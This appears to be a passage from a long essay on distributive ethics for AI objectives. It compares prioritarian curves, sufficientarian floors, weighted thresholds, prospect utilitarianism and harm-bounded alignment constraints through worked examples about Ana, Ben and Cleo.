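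Parfit doubts that equality explains the urgency. If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that brings the better off down to everyone else's level is in one way an improvement, even though it helps nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. It does not affect what he calls the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view only a person's absolute level matters, in the same way that people at high altitudes would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

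Parfit's units, like the points of welfare used here, represent roughly equal benefits, so a rise from 9 to 10 benefits a person about as much as a rise from 99 to 100. Prioritarians hold that the first rise still matters more morally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) puts the view as a formula. Each person's welfare w contributes an amount g(w), and the better outcome is the one with the higher sum:

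g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The weighting function g is strictly increasing, so more welfare always adds value. It is also strictly concave, so each further point of welfare adds less value than the one before. Utilitarians add up welfare, w, without this weighting.

### Three axioms

Prioritarians, unlike utilitarians, accept the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours what *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* (Adler 2013) calls a "non-leaky, non-rank-switching transfer". Suppose Cleo falls from 81 to 71 and Ana rises from 49 to 59. The principle counts this as an improvement because Ana gains exactly what Cleo loses and does not overtake her. Utilitarians are indifferent because the total stays at 130.

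Crisp accepts the principle only below his threshold, based on intuitions about fine wine for the rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with a case from the philosopher Nils Holtug about an extra century of life, which is much harder to be indifferent about than wine. Suppose a hundred years of life is enough, and someone can distribute a life-prolonging drug so that either half the population lives 300 years and the other half 100, or everyone lives 200. Everyone has enough in both outcomes and the total is the same, but the equal distribution seems better.

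A second axiom, separability, requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the welfare of people the choice doesn't affect. Buchak rejects it in *Relative Priority*, holding that the worse off matter more because they are worse off than others. One rule that fits this view multiplies the lowest welfare level by 3, the next by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. Suppose a policy raises Able from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick, on another planet, stays at 70. The score rises from 390 to 392. If Rick is at 10 instead, Able is no longer the worst off, so his gain is multiplied by 2 rather than 3, and the score falls from 230 to 228.

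Most prioritarians find it odd that Rick should decide the matter. An AI with such a target would need estimates of the welfare of everyone it could not affect, including the dead. This kind of worry does not move Temkin. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet, and thinks they should sacrifice more to do so when its inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe, and less when they are better off. A prioritarian can answer that the minerals do the same good in both cases, although in the second the travellers have reason to regret that they cannot send the asteroid to people who need it more.

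The third axiom is continuity, which strict priority violates. If a ranking satisfies all three axioms and strong Pareto, and depends only on the pattern of welfare and not on who has which level, it must be prioritarian. Welfarists who object to the jump at the floor and accept the other axioms are therefore committed to prioritarianism.

### The square root and steeper curves

The axioms do not determine how concave g should be. Economists often use a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson, g(w) = w^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or log w when γ is 1. The parameter γ measures inequality aversion. When γ is 0, the rule is utilitarian, and as γ grows, the ranking approaches leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* assumes that neither extreme is plausible.

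Setting γ at 0.5 gives the same ranking as the square root. If the AI raises Ana from 49 to 59, her contribution rises from 7 to 7.68, a gain of 0.68. Cleo, at 81, contributes 9. She would have to reach about 93.7 to add the same 0.68, a gain of about 12.7 points compared with Ana's ten.

Ben, at 51, has little left to complain about, because ten points for him are worth 0.67, or 98 per cent of what they are worth for Ana. Gains above the old line also count. Raising Ben from 51 to 81 adds 1.86, nearly three times as much as Ana's ten points. Value also changes continuously, without jumps. Under strict priority, a millionth of a point for Ana could decide whether Ben should be at 90 or at 60, whereas under the square root she would have to fall from 50 to about 28 before the ranking reversed.

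The table shows how such trade-offs change with γ. Its last column uses the earlier case, in which the AI can raise Ana by 1 point, Ben by 5 or Cleo by 20.

| γ | Gain Cleo needs to match Ana's ten points | People at 81 gaining one point each who outweigh Ana's ten | Whom the AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 10 | 11 | Cleo |
| 0.5 (square root) | 12.7 | 13 | Cleo |
| 1 (logarithm) | 16.5 | 16 | Cleo |
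| 3 | 126.6 | 35 | Ben |
| 4 | no gain is enough | 54 | Ben |
| 24 | no gain is enough | about 420,000 | Ana |
| leximin | no gain is enough | no number is enough | Ana |

The square root is a weak substitute for the floor for anyone who liked that the floor put Ana first, since it helps Cleo, just as a utilitarian would. Ana comes first only when γ is about 23 or higher, and the reply to the charge of indifference starts to fail at much lower values. When γ is above 1, g has a ceiling that it never reaches, so any one person's gains can add only a limited amount. When γ is 4, the AI would not give up Ana's ten points for any improvement in Cleo's life, even a thousand extra years. Cleo's gains still count, unlike under a rule that ignores welfare above the floor, but they may count for very little. Prioritarianism answers all three parts of the objection comfortably only if the curve is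 fairly gentle.

### Many small benefits

A gentle curve lets small gains to well-off people add up quickly. Under the square root, one-point gains to thirteen people at 81 outweigh Ana's ten-point gain. That may not seem alarming, since Ana's life is already tolerable and the thirteen gain more in total. But 111 such gains also outweigh lifting someone out of agony, from 1 to 51. Results like these led Crisp to move from prioritarianism to a threshold. A steeper curve requires more people, but for any finite γ some number is enough.

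Benbaji thinks Crisp drew the wrong lesson from such cases. In his view, they show that the size of a benefit matters more than the number of people who get it, and they don't support a threshold. He imagines 100,000 young people with a deadly disease. One medicine could cure one of them, and another could give them all one very pleasant day before they die. Benbaji would cure the one, even if the pleasant days add up to more welfare.

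A prioritarian can't use this claim, though it may be right. If ten people are at 49 and g is the square root, giving each of them one point is worth 0.71, while giving one of them ten points is worth 0.68. Spreading the benefits out is also better under every other strictly concave g, because the Pigou-Dalton principle requires it. Someone who wants large benefits to count for more than their share of the total has to give up that principle.

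A better defence is that the alternatives have problems of their own. Suppose the designers make two demands:

- A ten-point gain for one badly off person outweighs a one-point loss for each of any number of well-off people.
- A two-point loss for one person is acceptable if at least a hundred others gain five points each.

Both sound reasonable, but an AI that accepts both can make everyone worse off through steps it judges acceptable. Suppose six people are at 10 and 3,600 are at 90. Under the first demand, the AI can raise the six to 20, one at a time, lowering every well-off person by one point each time, which leaves the 3,600 at 84. Under the second, it can take two points from one of the six to give five points each to a hundred of the 3,600. If it does this six times to each of the six, with a different hundred every time, the six end at 8 and the 3,600 at 89. Sakamoto (2025) uses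 an argument of this form in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* to prove that no consistent ranking can meet both kinds of demand and also prefer outcomes that are better for everyone.

The conflict disappears if the second demand applies only when a large enough share of the population gains, and Sakamoto constructs rankings that work this way. But the judgement then depends on how many other people there are. A hundred gains might justify a small loss in a village but not in a country, even if no one else in the country is affected. Economists usually want a ranking to stay the same when every person in it is copied the same number of times, a condition they call replication invariance. According to *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), anyone who accepts that condition and never lets tiny gains to the well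 off justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off has to give the worst off full priority. The AI would then impose substantial losses on any number of well-off people for a tiny gain to one of the worst off.

Prioritarians give up the first demand, though most people would probably like to keep both. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010), a questionnaire study, found that a majority of participants rejected both sacrificing one person for many tiny gains and sacrificing many people for one tiny gain. The thirteen people at 81 therefore count against prioritarianism, but they do not show that a threshold does better, since strict priority for people below a floor allows many people to be sacrificed for one tiny gain.

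### Choosing the curve

A critic of prioritarianism can ask why γ is 0.5 and not 2, just as a critic of the floor asks why it is at 50 and not 48. The idea that the worse off matter more does not determine the value of γ. Parfit says there may be no precise answer to how large a benefit to the better off must be to outweigh a benefit to the worse off, though in many cases the answer will be clear.

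The verdict on Parfit's opening example depends on the curve. With the figures he gives the two children, moving to the suburb is better under the square root, as it is under utilitarianism. Moving to the city is better only when γ is about 1.9 or more. Parfit did not mean his figures to be exact, but someone who feels strongly that the family should move to the city and also thinks that Cleo should need only a few more points than Ana may be unable to satisfy both intuitions with a single value of γ.

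Nebel and Stefansson, in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, find a more general tension, adapted from the economist Matthew Rabin's work on attitudes to risk. Suppose everyone starts at the same level, and the AI refuses to let half of them lose 10 points so that the other half can gain 11. This seems like a modest concern for the worse off, but if the AI refuses at every starting level, it must also refuse to let half the population lose 100 points so that the other half can gain any amount at all. Each refusal implies that the weight of a point falls by roughly a tenth over the next twenty points. Weights that keep shrinking at this rate have a finite sum, so even unlimited gains have limited value.

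The square root function avoids this problem because it rules out the exchange at some levels but not all. The exchange is unacceptable when everyone is at 49 and acceptable when everyone is at 81. Prioritarians who take this approach have to say that modest inequalities among the well off hardly matter, which brings them fairly close to Crisp in practice.

Still, an arbitrary γ does less damage than an arbitrary line. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the gain Cleo needs to match Ana's ten points rises from 12.7 to 13.4. Under strict priority, lowering the floor from 50 to 48 took Ana from absolute priority over Ben to no priority at all. People could vote on γ, just as they could on a floor, and the losing side would have less to complain about. The choice of g needs a justification as much as the choice of a line does, but that justification can be imperfect.

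### Measuring welfare at every level

An AI applying a strict floor mostly has to know who is below it and by how much, while one applying prioritarianism has to compare gains to people at 49, 81 and 300. Parfit warns that such figures "misleadingly suggest precision", and believes that even in principle there are no precise differences in how well off people are.

Prioritarians can reply that every target that counts gains above the floor needs comparisons of this kind, and that their own view can tolerate rough ones. If the AI can only place Ana between 46 and 52, the weight of an extra point for her varies by about 6 per cent. Under strict priority, the same uncertainty leaves open whether she outranks everyone above the floor or has no priority. Errors about the size of a benefit are more serious, but equally so for utilitarians.

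The Atkinson family also needs a zero point, which the scale used so far did not need. That scale requires only that equal steps represent equal differences, so adding 100 to everyone's score does not affect who gains more than whom, but it does change the square roots. With Ana at 149 and Cleo at 181, Cleo must gain only 11 points, not 12.7, to match Ana's gain of ten. The designers would therefore have to decide which life counts as zero, and use a different function for any life below it, because negative numbers have no real square root.

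Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism at all. If someone calls √w a person's welfare instead of w, the prioritarian sum becomes an ordinary utilitarian total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two scales imply different facts. When Ana and Cleo each rise by ten points on the w scale, they gain equally on that scale, but Ana gains more on the √w scale. An account of welfare should settle which scale is correct before anyone applies moral weights. Otherwise, AI designers might apply the discount twice if they take welfare scores from a source that already discounts gains to the well off, such as a survey of life satisfaction.

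### Weights before or after risk

An AI rarely knows exactly what its choices will lead to. Suppose a coin toss will leave one of two people at a welfare level of 80 and the other at 20, so each has an expected welfare of 50. A prioritarian can apply the weights to the welfare levels that might result or to each person's expected welfare, and the two methods value the coin toss differently.

If the AI uses ex post prioritarianism, it applies the weights to each person's welfare in each outcome of the coin toss, then averages the outcomes' scores. The toss then scores the same as both people being at 45 for certain. The AI would therefore prefer a certain 46 for each of them, although both would have higher expected welfare with the toss.

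If it applies the weights before the toss (ex ante prioritarianism), it takes the square root of each person's expected welfare and so prefers the toss to a certain 49 for each. But it can predict that, whichever way the coin lands, it will rank the result below 49 for each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that no prioritarian rule avoids both kinds of trouble if expected welfare measures how good a risky prospect is for a person. One compromise converts each possible result into the welfare level that would be equally good if everyone had it (here 45), then averages those levels. When everyone shares the same fate, this rule agrees with what is best for each person. But it violates separability under risk, so the AI's choice could depend on people it cannot affect.

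Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raise the problem in the case of Anandi, who will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability. Doctors must treat her before they know which. The treatment for the severe impairment would leave her at a welfare level of 4 if her impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The other treatment would leave her at 2 or 10, respectively. Her expected welfare is 5.5 with the first and 6 with the second, but the average square root of her welfare is 2.32 with the first and 2.29 with the second. Ex post prioritarianism therefore recommends the treatment that is worse for her in expectation, although nobody else is affected.

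Some prioritarians answer that their weights are only for settling conflicts between people, so they do not apply to Anandi. Holtug accepts the recommendation because he thinks helping someone is more urgent in a future where she is badly off. Prioritarians can also point out that, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, every ranking other than the utilitarian one, not just theirs, must give up either expected-value reasoning about outcomes or the principle that a prospect is better if it is better for some people in expectation and worse for nobody.

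Another reply rejects the assumption about expected welfare. Perhaps a chance of losing ten points is worse for Anandi than an equal chance of gaining ten is good for her. If her aversion to risk has exactly the same curve as g, ex post prioritarianism satisfies all the axioms, and utilitarianism becomes the view that conflicts with people's interests. The match would be a remarkable coincidence unless g were derived from attitudes to risk. Some arguments for prioritarianism derive g that way, but doing so abandons Parfit's idea that the extra weight is purely moral.

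Weighting the final outcomes, as ex post prioritarianism does, is the natural choice for an AI that learns by maximising expected reward, because the target can be a single numerical score. Adler and colleagues prove that it is also the only form of prioritarianism that combines expected-value reasoning with continuity, separability under risk, and the strong Pareto and Pigou-Dalton principles for outcomes without risk. The choice matters most when many people face separate risks. For the million people who each had a 10 per cent chance of ending at 0 instead of 60, ex ante prioritarianism treats the prospect as equal to a certain 54 for everyone. Ex post prioritarianism with the square root treats it as equal to only 48.6, because it alone gives extra weight to the misery of those who will end at 0.

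## Designs between a strict floor and prioritarianism

A gentle prioritarian curve treats Ana and Ben almost alike, but it also has the AI help Cleo first and gives the floor no role. Several philosophers have tried to keep a special level of welfare without giving strict priority to everyone below it. Their rules differ mainly in how much value an extra point of welfare adds at each level, which is called its weight. In the examples below, the AI can again raise Ana from 49 to 50, Ben from 51 to 56, or Cleo from 81 to 101.

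### Extra weight below the floor

After arguing that strict priority is excessive, Knight suggests that sufficientarians adopt weighted sufficientarianism. On this view, giving people enough is an important goal that other goals can outweigh. In a simple version, a point of welfare counts five times as much below the floor as above it:

- g(w) = 5w when w is 50 or less;
- g(w) = 250 + (w − 50) when w is more than 50.

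Ana's single point is then worth 5, as are Ben's five points, and Cleo's twenty are worth 20, so the AI helps Cleo. Gains above the floor now count, but it doesn't matter who gets them. The AI has no reason to prefer ten points for Ben to ten points for Cleo, so Casal's complaint about unfair distribution above the line still applies. The design satisfies continuity, since value has a kink at 50 but no jump. The charge of arbitrariness still partly applies. If the AI has one point to give, Ana's claim is five times as strong as Ben's. The gap narrows for larger benefits, because most of a large benefit to Ana lies above the floor. Ten points are worth 14 if they go to her and 10 if they go to him.

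Ana comes first only if the weight below the floor is more than 20, but the AI would then also take 20 points from Cleo to give Ana one. Knight shows how a high weight leads to the same verdicts as strict priority. Suppose the threshold is 100 and points below it have a weight of 101. Two people at 200 and 99 then have a combined value of 20,199, while two people each at 100 have 20,200, so the AI still chooses the second outcome.

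This simple version also treats a point for the patient at 20 the same as a point for Ana. Knight expects weighted sufficientarians to add a prioritarian curve, which would favour the patient over Ana, and Ben over Cleo. Weighted sufficientarians would then have to justify the curve, the threshold, and the weight of reaching the threshold relative to the curve. Knight's fuller version also accounts for personal responsibility, which requires another weight. Strict priority needs no such weights, and Knight counts this in its favour.

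### Priority that fades out

Benbaji describes a milder view, "weak sufficientarianism", though he defends a different one. On this view, benefits to people below the threshold matter more the worse off those people are, but this extra weight shrinks continuously to zero at the threshold. Above it, only the size of the benefits and the number of recipients count. Benbaji contrasts this with prioritarianism, under which priority runs out only when a life could not be better.

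Suppose the weight of a point falls steadily from 5 at a welfare level of 0 to 1 at the floor, and stays at 1 above it:

- g(w) = 5w − 0.04w² when w is 50 or less;
- g(w) = 100 + w when w is more than 50.

Ana's point is now worth 1.04, Ben's five are worth 5 and Cleo's twenty are worth 20. Ben no longer has a complaint, since neither value nor weight changes suddenly at the line, but this is because Ana has lost nearly all her priority. The design still gives considerable priority to the patient at 20, for whom a point is worth about 3.4.

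The designers could restore some of Ana's priority by moving the threshold to 100. If the weight again falls steadily from 5 to 1, a further point has a weight of 3.04 for Ana, 2.96 for Ben and 1.76 for Cleo. Benbaji observes that weak sufficientarians can always answer critics by raising the threshold until it fits their intuitions about who should have priority. Defenders of strict priority can't, because they would then have to give absolute priority to people just below a very high threshold.

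Above the threshold, this design works like the simple version of Knight's. Gains count, but it doesn't matter who gets them, so Casal's complaint applies too.

### Shields's shift

Liam Shields proposes replacing the negative thesis with a "shift thesis". On this thesis, quoted in Hickey's *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (2023), there is a "discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight" of reasons to benefit people once they have enough. Reasons to help a person weaken as she becomes better off, and the rate at which they weaken changes abruptly at the threshold. Shields's graph, which Nielsen reproduces, shows a line that bends at the threshold.

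In one function of this kind, the weight of a point falls steadily from 8 at a welfare level of 0 to 2 at the floor. Above the floor it is 100/w, so it falls more slowly, to 1 at a level of 100 and 0.5 at 200:

- g(w) = 8w − 0.06w² when w is 50 or less;
- g(w) = 250 + 100 ln(w/50) when w is more than 50.

Ana's point is worth 2.06, Ben's five are worth 9.35 and Cleo's twenty are worth 22.07. This design answers all three parts of the objection about as well as prioritarianism does, because it is a form of prioritarianism, one that Shields himself calls non-uniform. The threshold now marks only a change in how fast the weights fall, and an AI that followed a smooth curve with similar weights would behave almost identically.

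The shift thesis is also very permissive. Benbaji's fading priority satisfies it, because the weight falls up to the threshold and then stops falling. Davies reads Shields as meaning that the weight itself drops at the threshold, which would make the view closer to Knight's.

Nielsen thinks Shields's view involves two lines rather than a single bent one. One represents a strong reason to bring people up to the threshold, and the other represents weaker reasons, such as fairness, that take over once people reach it. Shields then has to explain how these reasons compare. Suppose the threshold is 5, and the choice is between having all six people in a group at 5 and having five at 1,000 and the sixth at 3. According to Nielsen, Shields agrees with prioritarians that the second outcome is better, which requires letting other reasons outweigh the reason to bring the sixth person up to 5. Nielsen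 objects that sufficiency then becomes one consideration among many, and that someone below the threshold could lose help because of a strong enough claim based on responsibility.

Designers who have rejected strict priority can accept that result, since they wanted other considerations to count. They still need to decide what counts above the floor. Hickey points out that dropping the negative thesis only makes room for concern about people above the threshold, and that a theory must also include an account of that concern.

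### Several lines

Benbaji's view has at least three thresholds. Below the lowest, a human being is no longer a person. The next separates lives full of pain and need from better ones. Above the highest, any small benefit is a luxury. Benbaji holds that the more of these thresholds someone is below, the more it matters to benefit them.

Benbaji's argument for the lowest threshold is that being a person is all or nothing, although the capacities that make someone a person come in degrees. Suppose one individual will fall from −30 to −31, and so cease to be a person, unless he receives resources that would otherwise raise someone else from −25 to −20. Benbaji thinks it is more urgent to help the first individual, although the second would gain five times as much. He thinks the first would have no priority at all if his personhood were secure. He also thinks philosophers overlook such differences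 because they translate "badly off" into points on a scale, where no point looks special.

Benbaji argues for the threshold of pain by imagining a pill that can either spare one person a painful experience, raising the value of that moment for him from −1 to 0, or give another person pleasure worth 10. Benbaji would spare the pain. He acknowledges in a footnote that a utilitarian will object that the pain should have had a larger negative number if relieving it matters more than giving the pleasure. He grants that one could describe the case this way, but finds it more natural to give relieving the pain more moral weight. An AI's designers would again risk double counting if they applied this extra weight to a measure of welfare that already reflected how bad pain is.

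To apply the idea to Ana, Ben and Cleo, suppose there are lines at 20, 50 and 80. A point's weight is one more than the number of lines above it, so a point counts 4 below 20, 3 from 20 to 50, 2 from 50 to 80, and 1 above 80. Ana's one point is worth 3, Ben's five points are worth 10 and Cleo's twenty are worth 20. These weights leave out Benbaji's further claim that the size of a benefit matters more than the number of people who receive it.

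Ben fares better here than with a single line, because a point for Ana is worth one and a half times as much as a point for him, instead of five times, and he now has priority over Cleo. But someone at 79 has twice Cleo's claim, so more people can complain about narrowly missing a line, even if each has less to complain about. Adding more lines with smaller steps would shrink the complaints until the design became indistinguishable from a smooth prioritarian curve. Benbaji would not want that, because he thinks differences between people on the same side of every line don't matter, so someone at 21 would have no priority over Ana.

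Hickey argues that a sufficientarian who already defends one threshold concedes little by adding another. That is a fair reply to someone who objects to thresholds as such, but the designers would still have to choose a level and a weight for each one. Hickey's own second threshold is an upper limit on resources. It doesn't carry over easily to welfare, because a life can hardly be too good, even if a person can perhaps have too much money. Adding thresholds also doesn't guarantee continuity. Robert Huseby's view has one threshold for subsistence and another for contentment, and gives people below the upper one absolute priority over people above it. If gains above the upper threshold still count, the ranking jumps at that threshold.

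### A curve from psychology

Chung's prospect utilitarianism keeps the utilitarian sum and bases its threshold on human psychology. The shape of its welfare function comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current situation. In *Prospect Utilitarianism and the Original Position*, Chung (2023) uses this finding to define a function from a person's resources to her welfare. The function is convex below the reference point, so each further unit of resources adds more welfare than the one before, and concave above it, so each further unit adds less. It is also steeper everywhere below the reference point than anywhere above it.

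Because the curve runs from resources to welfare, prospect utilitarians give every point of welfare the same weight. If the AI can give Ana one point, Ben five or Cleo twenty, it helps Cleo, as any utilitarian would. To see what the curve does, let the numbers stand for units of resources instead, with the reference point at 50. A function with the right shape is:

- u(x) = 2x + 0.02x² when x is 50 or less;
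- u(x) = 150 + 50 ln(x/50) when x is more than 50.

One more unit of resources now produces 3.98 points of welfare for Ana, 0.97 for Ben and 0.61 for Cleo. The AI gives it to Ana only because that maximises total welfare. Prospect utilitarianism satisfies continuity and counts all gains in welfare above the line. There is also an answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since the line is supposed to mark a fact about how much good resources do. But an AI with this target has no welfare floor. Someone with only 20 units would gain just 2.82 points from another unit, so the AI would give it to Ana even though that person is much worse off.

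### When not everyone can be saved

Chung's original argument for this curve relied partly on lifeboat cases, which Frankfurt introduced in 1987. In these cases, there are too few supplies to keep everyone alive. If the passengers share them equally, all die, but if some take more than an equal share, those people survive. Most people think it better that some survive.

Suppose two people have nothing, each needs 50 units to live, and there are 50 units in total. Cato and Chung argue that prioritarians must divide the units equally, because the Pigou-Dalton principle ranks (25, 25) above (50, 0). With the square root as the weighting function, the equal division scores 10 and the unequal one 7.07. They make the same objection to Crisp's and Huseby's versions of sufficientarianism, arguing that both give priority to the worse off below the threshold. Under the curve from prospect theory, the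 unequal division produces 150 points of welfare and the equal one 125, so the unequal division ranks higher and one person lives.

This argument treats supplies and welfare as interchangeable, but a person in a lifeboat who gets half the water she needs doesn't get half the welfare, because she soon dies. Suppose an equal division leaves both people at a welfare level of 1 for this reason, while an unequal one leaves them at 50 and 0. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare gets 2 for the equal division and 7.07 for the unequal one, and so saves one person. Prioritarians let everyone die only if they equalise the wrong thing, as an AI would if it measured patients' welfare by the medicine they had received and gave them all half-doses.

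Davies makes a related reply, that sufficientarians care about benefits and value resources only as a means to them. Crisp's rule explicitly gives more weight to larger benefits below the threshold, and survival is a very large benefit. Chung had called such allowances exceptions to the rule, but Davies points out that the size of a benefit counts in every case. Cato and Chung answer that Crisp and Huseby admit their views can favour small benefits over huge ones. But the passages Cato and Chung quote compare small benefits to people below the threshold with large benefits to people above it, whereas everyone in the lifeboat starts below it.

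But if an equal division really would leave both people with lives at 25, nobody dies and sharing is not obviously wrong. Cato and Chung disagree here. According to a footnote, Cato does not accept that saving some is the right answer in lifeboat cases, and some sufficientarians may prefer (5, 5) to an unequal division of 10 units even when the threshold is 10.

The headcount rule favors saving some people if the threshold is survival. But Davies notes that if the threshold is a comfortable life that no passenger will reach, the rule gives no reason to save anyone.

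### A bonus for reaching the floor

Cato and Chung also try to build a floor rule, Sufficientarianism S, that saves people even when supplies and welfare are proportional. Each person below the floor contributes g(w) − g(α) to the value of the outcome, where α is a second level at or above the floor, and everyone else contributes nothing. If the floor is 50, raising someone to it therefore adds a bonus of g(α) − g(50) to the outcome's value, on top of the value of the welfare she gains.

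Let g be the square root. If α is 50, there is no bonus. The equal division then scores −4.14 and saving one person scores −7.07, so the AI divides equally. If α is 144, the equal division scores −14 and saving one person scores −12, so the AI saves one. The two divisions are equally good when α is 100. Proposition 7 generalises this by showing that, in any lifeboat case, the rule brings as many people as possible up to the threshold if α is large enough.

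How large α has to be depends on how many people in the lifeboat case cannot be saved. With the square root and a floor of 50, α must be at least √(50(n + 1)), where n is the number who cannot be saved. If n is a million, the bonus has to be about a thousand times the value of raising someone from 0 to 50. Cato and Chung note that the rule approaches the headcount rule as the bonus grows without limit.

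A large bonus also has unattractive effects outside lifeboat cases. Cato and Chung compare (10, 2, 1) with (9, 8, 8) when the threshold is 10. A headcount rule ranks the first outcome higher because one person has enough, while a rule based on shortfalls may rank the second higher. With the square root, Sufficientarianism S ranks the first higher once α is more than about 39, and α must be at least 40 to save one person in a lifeboat with four passengers and enough supplies for one. An AI whose target used an α that large would let two people drop from 8 to 2 and 1 in order to raise a third from 9 to 10.

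According to Proposition 8, the ranking is discontinuous whenever α is above the threshold, because any fixed bonus for reaching the floor creates a discontinuity. With α at 144, someone a millionth of a point short of the floor misses a bonus of 4.93, so giving her that millionth is worth as much as raising someone else from 0 to 24. The rule also ignores gains above the floor. It ranks Ana first because her point is worth 5 and Ben's and Cleo's gains are worth nothing, but all three parts of the objection apply to it.

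Cato and Chung mention one technical way to avoid the discontinuity, which is to record only whether each person has enough. Any function on a finite set of values is continuous, so the jump disappears mathematically. But the AI could not then distinguish someone just below the floor from someone in misery, so this measure suits only the headcount rule.

They also object that the bonus is circular, because its size is chosen to produce the desired result in lifeboat cases. A better explanation of why some people should be saved is that survival is very good for them. A sound measure of welfare would include this benefit without a bonus.

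### Prospect utilitarianism's own threshold

Cato and Chung conclude by asking why anyone should prefer sufficientarianism to prospect utilitarianism, which avoids the jump and saves people in lifeboats. Davies had already objected that prospect utilitarianism, as Chung originally proposed it, needs a threshold too. Chung set that threshold at the resources a person needs "to adequately function as a normal human being", and Davies asks what period this covers. Suppose Hamza has a condition that will clear up in a month, while Ilse is well now but within a year will be permanently unable to function adequately. If only the present counts, the AI treats Hamza. If adequate functioning means reaching the age of eighty, twenty more years for a sixty-year-old count for more than twenty more years for a child of ten who can't live past thirty. A utilitarian can avoid both results by adding up how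 well each person functions over time, so this is not Davies's strongest objection.

The case of Josiah and Kate is harder to answer. Neither can function adequately. Kate will die without treatment, and with it she would be as well off as Josiah already is. Treatment would bring Josiah close to the threshold but not up to it. Prospect utilitarians have to help Josiah, because below the threshold, resources do more good the closer a person is to it. With the function above, going from 20 units to 40 produces 64 points of welfare, while going from 0 to 20 produces only 48. The convex part of the curve causes this result and also makes the AI save someone in the lifeboat.

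Davies also argues that prospect theory gives the proposal little support. To get the results Chung wants, everyone's curve would have to change shape at adequate functioning and nowhere else. But Kahneman and Tversky found that reference points depend on what people have and expect. The same wealth can be poverty to one person and riches to another, and someone who needs $60,000 for a house may value extra money most when they are just short of that sum. Suppose Cleo is used to having 90 units of resources, and Ana, after years of hardship, is used to having 40. Cleo is then below her reference point at 81 and Ana is above hers at 49, so the AI gives the next unit to Cleo. Advertising could shift reference points in the same way.

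In the 2023 article, Chung sets the reference point by an ethical argument in which people choose it, along with principles of justice, without knowing their own place in society. It could be an equal share of society's initial resources, or the amount each group needs to make full use of its basic liberties. Chung adds that Kahneman and Tversky never meant prospect theory to be normative. The shape of the curve therefore comes from psychology, but its position comes from a moral judgement, and the experiments do not show that people's welfare follows a different pattern above and below the point that judgement selects. Prospect utilitarians must still justify a threshold, as sufficientarians must.

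### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with strict priority and the square root. Its lifeboat column assumes that 50 units are available for two people who have nothing and that, except under prospect utilitarianism, half the supplies give half the welfare. If half the supplies would leave both people close to zero, every design in the table saves one of them.

| Design | Jump in value at a line | Sudden drop in weight | Concern above the line | Lifeboat verdict | What designers must justify |
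|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, with prioritarian weights below the floor | no, but the ranking jumps | yes, to a tie-break | only when shortfalls are equal | shares equally | floor, curve below it |
| Weight 5 below the floor, 1 above | no | yes, from 5 to 1 | all gains count equally | indifferent | floor, relative weight |
| Fading priority | no | no | all gains count equally | shares equally | threshold, curve below it |
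| Shift in the rate of decline | no | no, but the decline slows | gains count more for the worse off | shares equally | threshold, curves on both sides |
| Lines at 20, 50 and 80 | no | yes, at each line | gains count more below the next line | shares equally | each line, each weight |
| Prospect utilitarianism | no | none for welfare, but resources suddenly do less good | all welfare gains count equally | saves one | reference point, shape of the curve |
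| Sufficientarianism S, with α at 144 | yes | yes, to zero | none | saves one | floor, curve, size of the bonus |
| Square-root prioritarianism | no | no | gains count more for the worse off | shares equally | curve, zero point |

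## Floors and graded weights in AI objectives

Building one of these designs into an AI system requires a formula that a computer can optimise. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe the usual one, a weighted average of people's utilities in which a planner chooses the weights. They point out that even equal weights express a view about distribution. So does training a model for accuracy, which counts every correct prediction equally no matter who benefits.

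According to Rosenfeld and Xu, a planner can also choose weights that secure a minimum for everyone. But they assign each weight to a person or type of person, and it stays the same however well off the AI's choices leave that person. If Ana needs a weight of 25 to get help when her welfare is 49, she still has that weight when her welfare is 90. Designers who want Ana's priority to depend on her welfare can impose a floor as a constraint, or use weights that fall as welfare rises.

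### A floor as a constraint

Wojtowicz and colleagues call their version of a floor harm-bounded alignment. Let Uₙ be the welfare that person n gets from the system, wₙ her weight and bₙ her floor. The system should:

maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n.

They suggest four ways to set the floor:

- at zero, so that nobody does worse than with a system that chooses at random;
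- at the welfare each person would get from a lottery that picks one person and follows that person's preferences;
- at a loss of no more than a chosen fraction of the most welfare the system could give that person;
- at the highest level that the system can secure for everyone at once.

The charge of indifference fails because gains above the floor still count. But with equal weights, the system has no reason to give 30 points to Ben rather than to Cleo.

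Unlike strict priority, a constraint can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the AI can raise Ana only to 49.5. Under strict priority, it should still help her, because a smaller shortfall is better than a larger one, but a constraint of 50 rules out every option. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a best option exists only if some option meets all the floors. Their own four floors always satisfy this condition, because each depends on what the system can achieve. An absolute floor of 50 may not, since the incurable patient at 20 would remain below it whatever the AI did.

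The designers could instead set the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach. If the patient can get no further than 20.1, that becomes the floor for the whole population. The AI must then secure her last tenth of a point no matter what else it must give up, while Ana, at 49, has no protection. Setting each person's floor by what is possible for her would solve this, but it would guarantee the least to the people in the worst circumstances.

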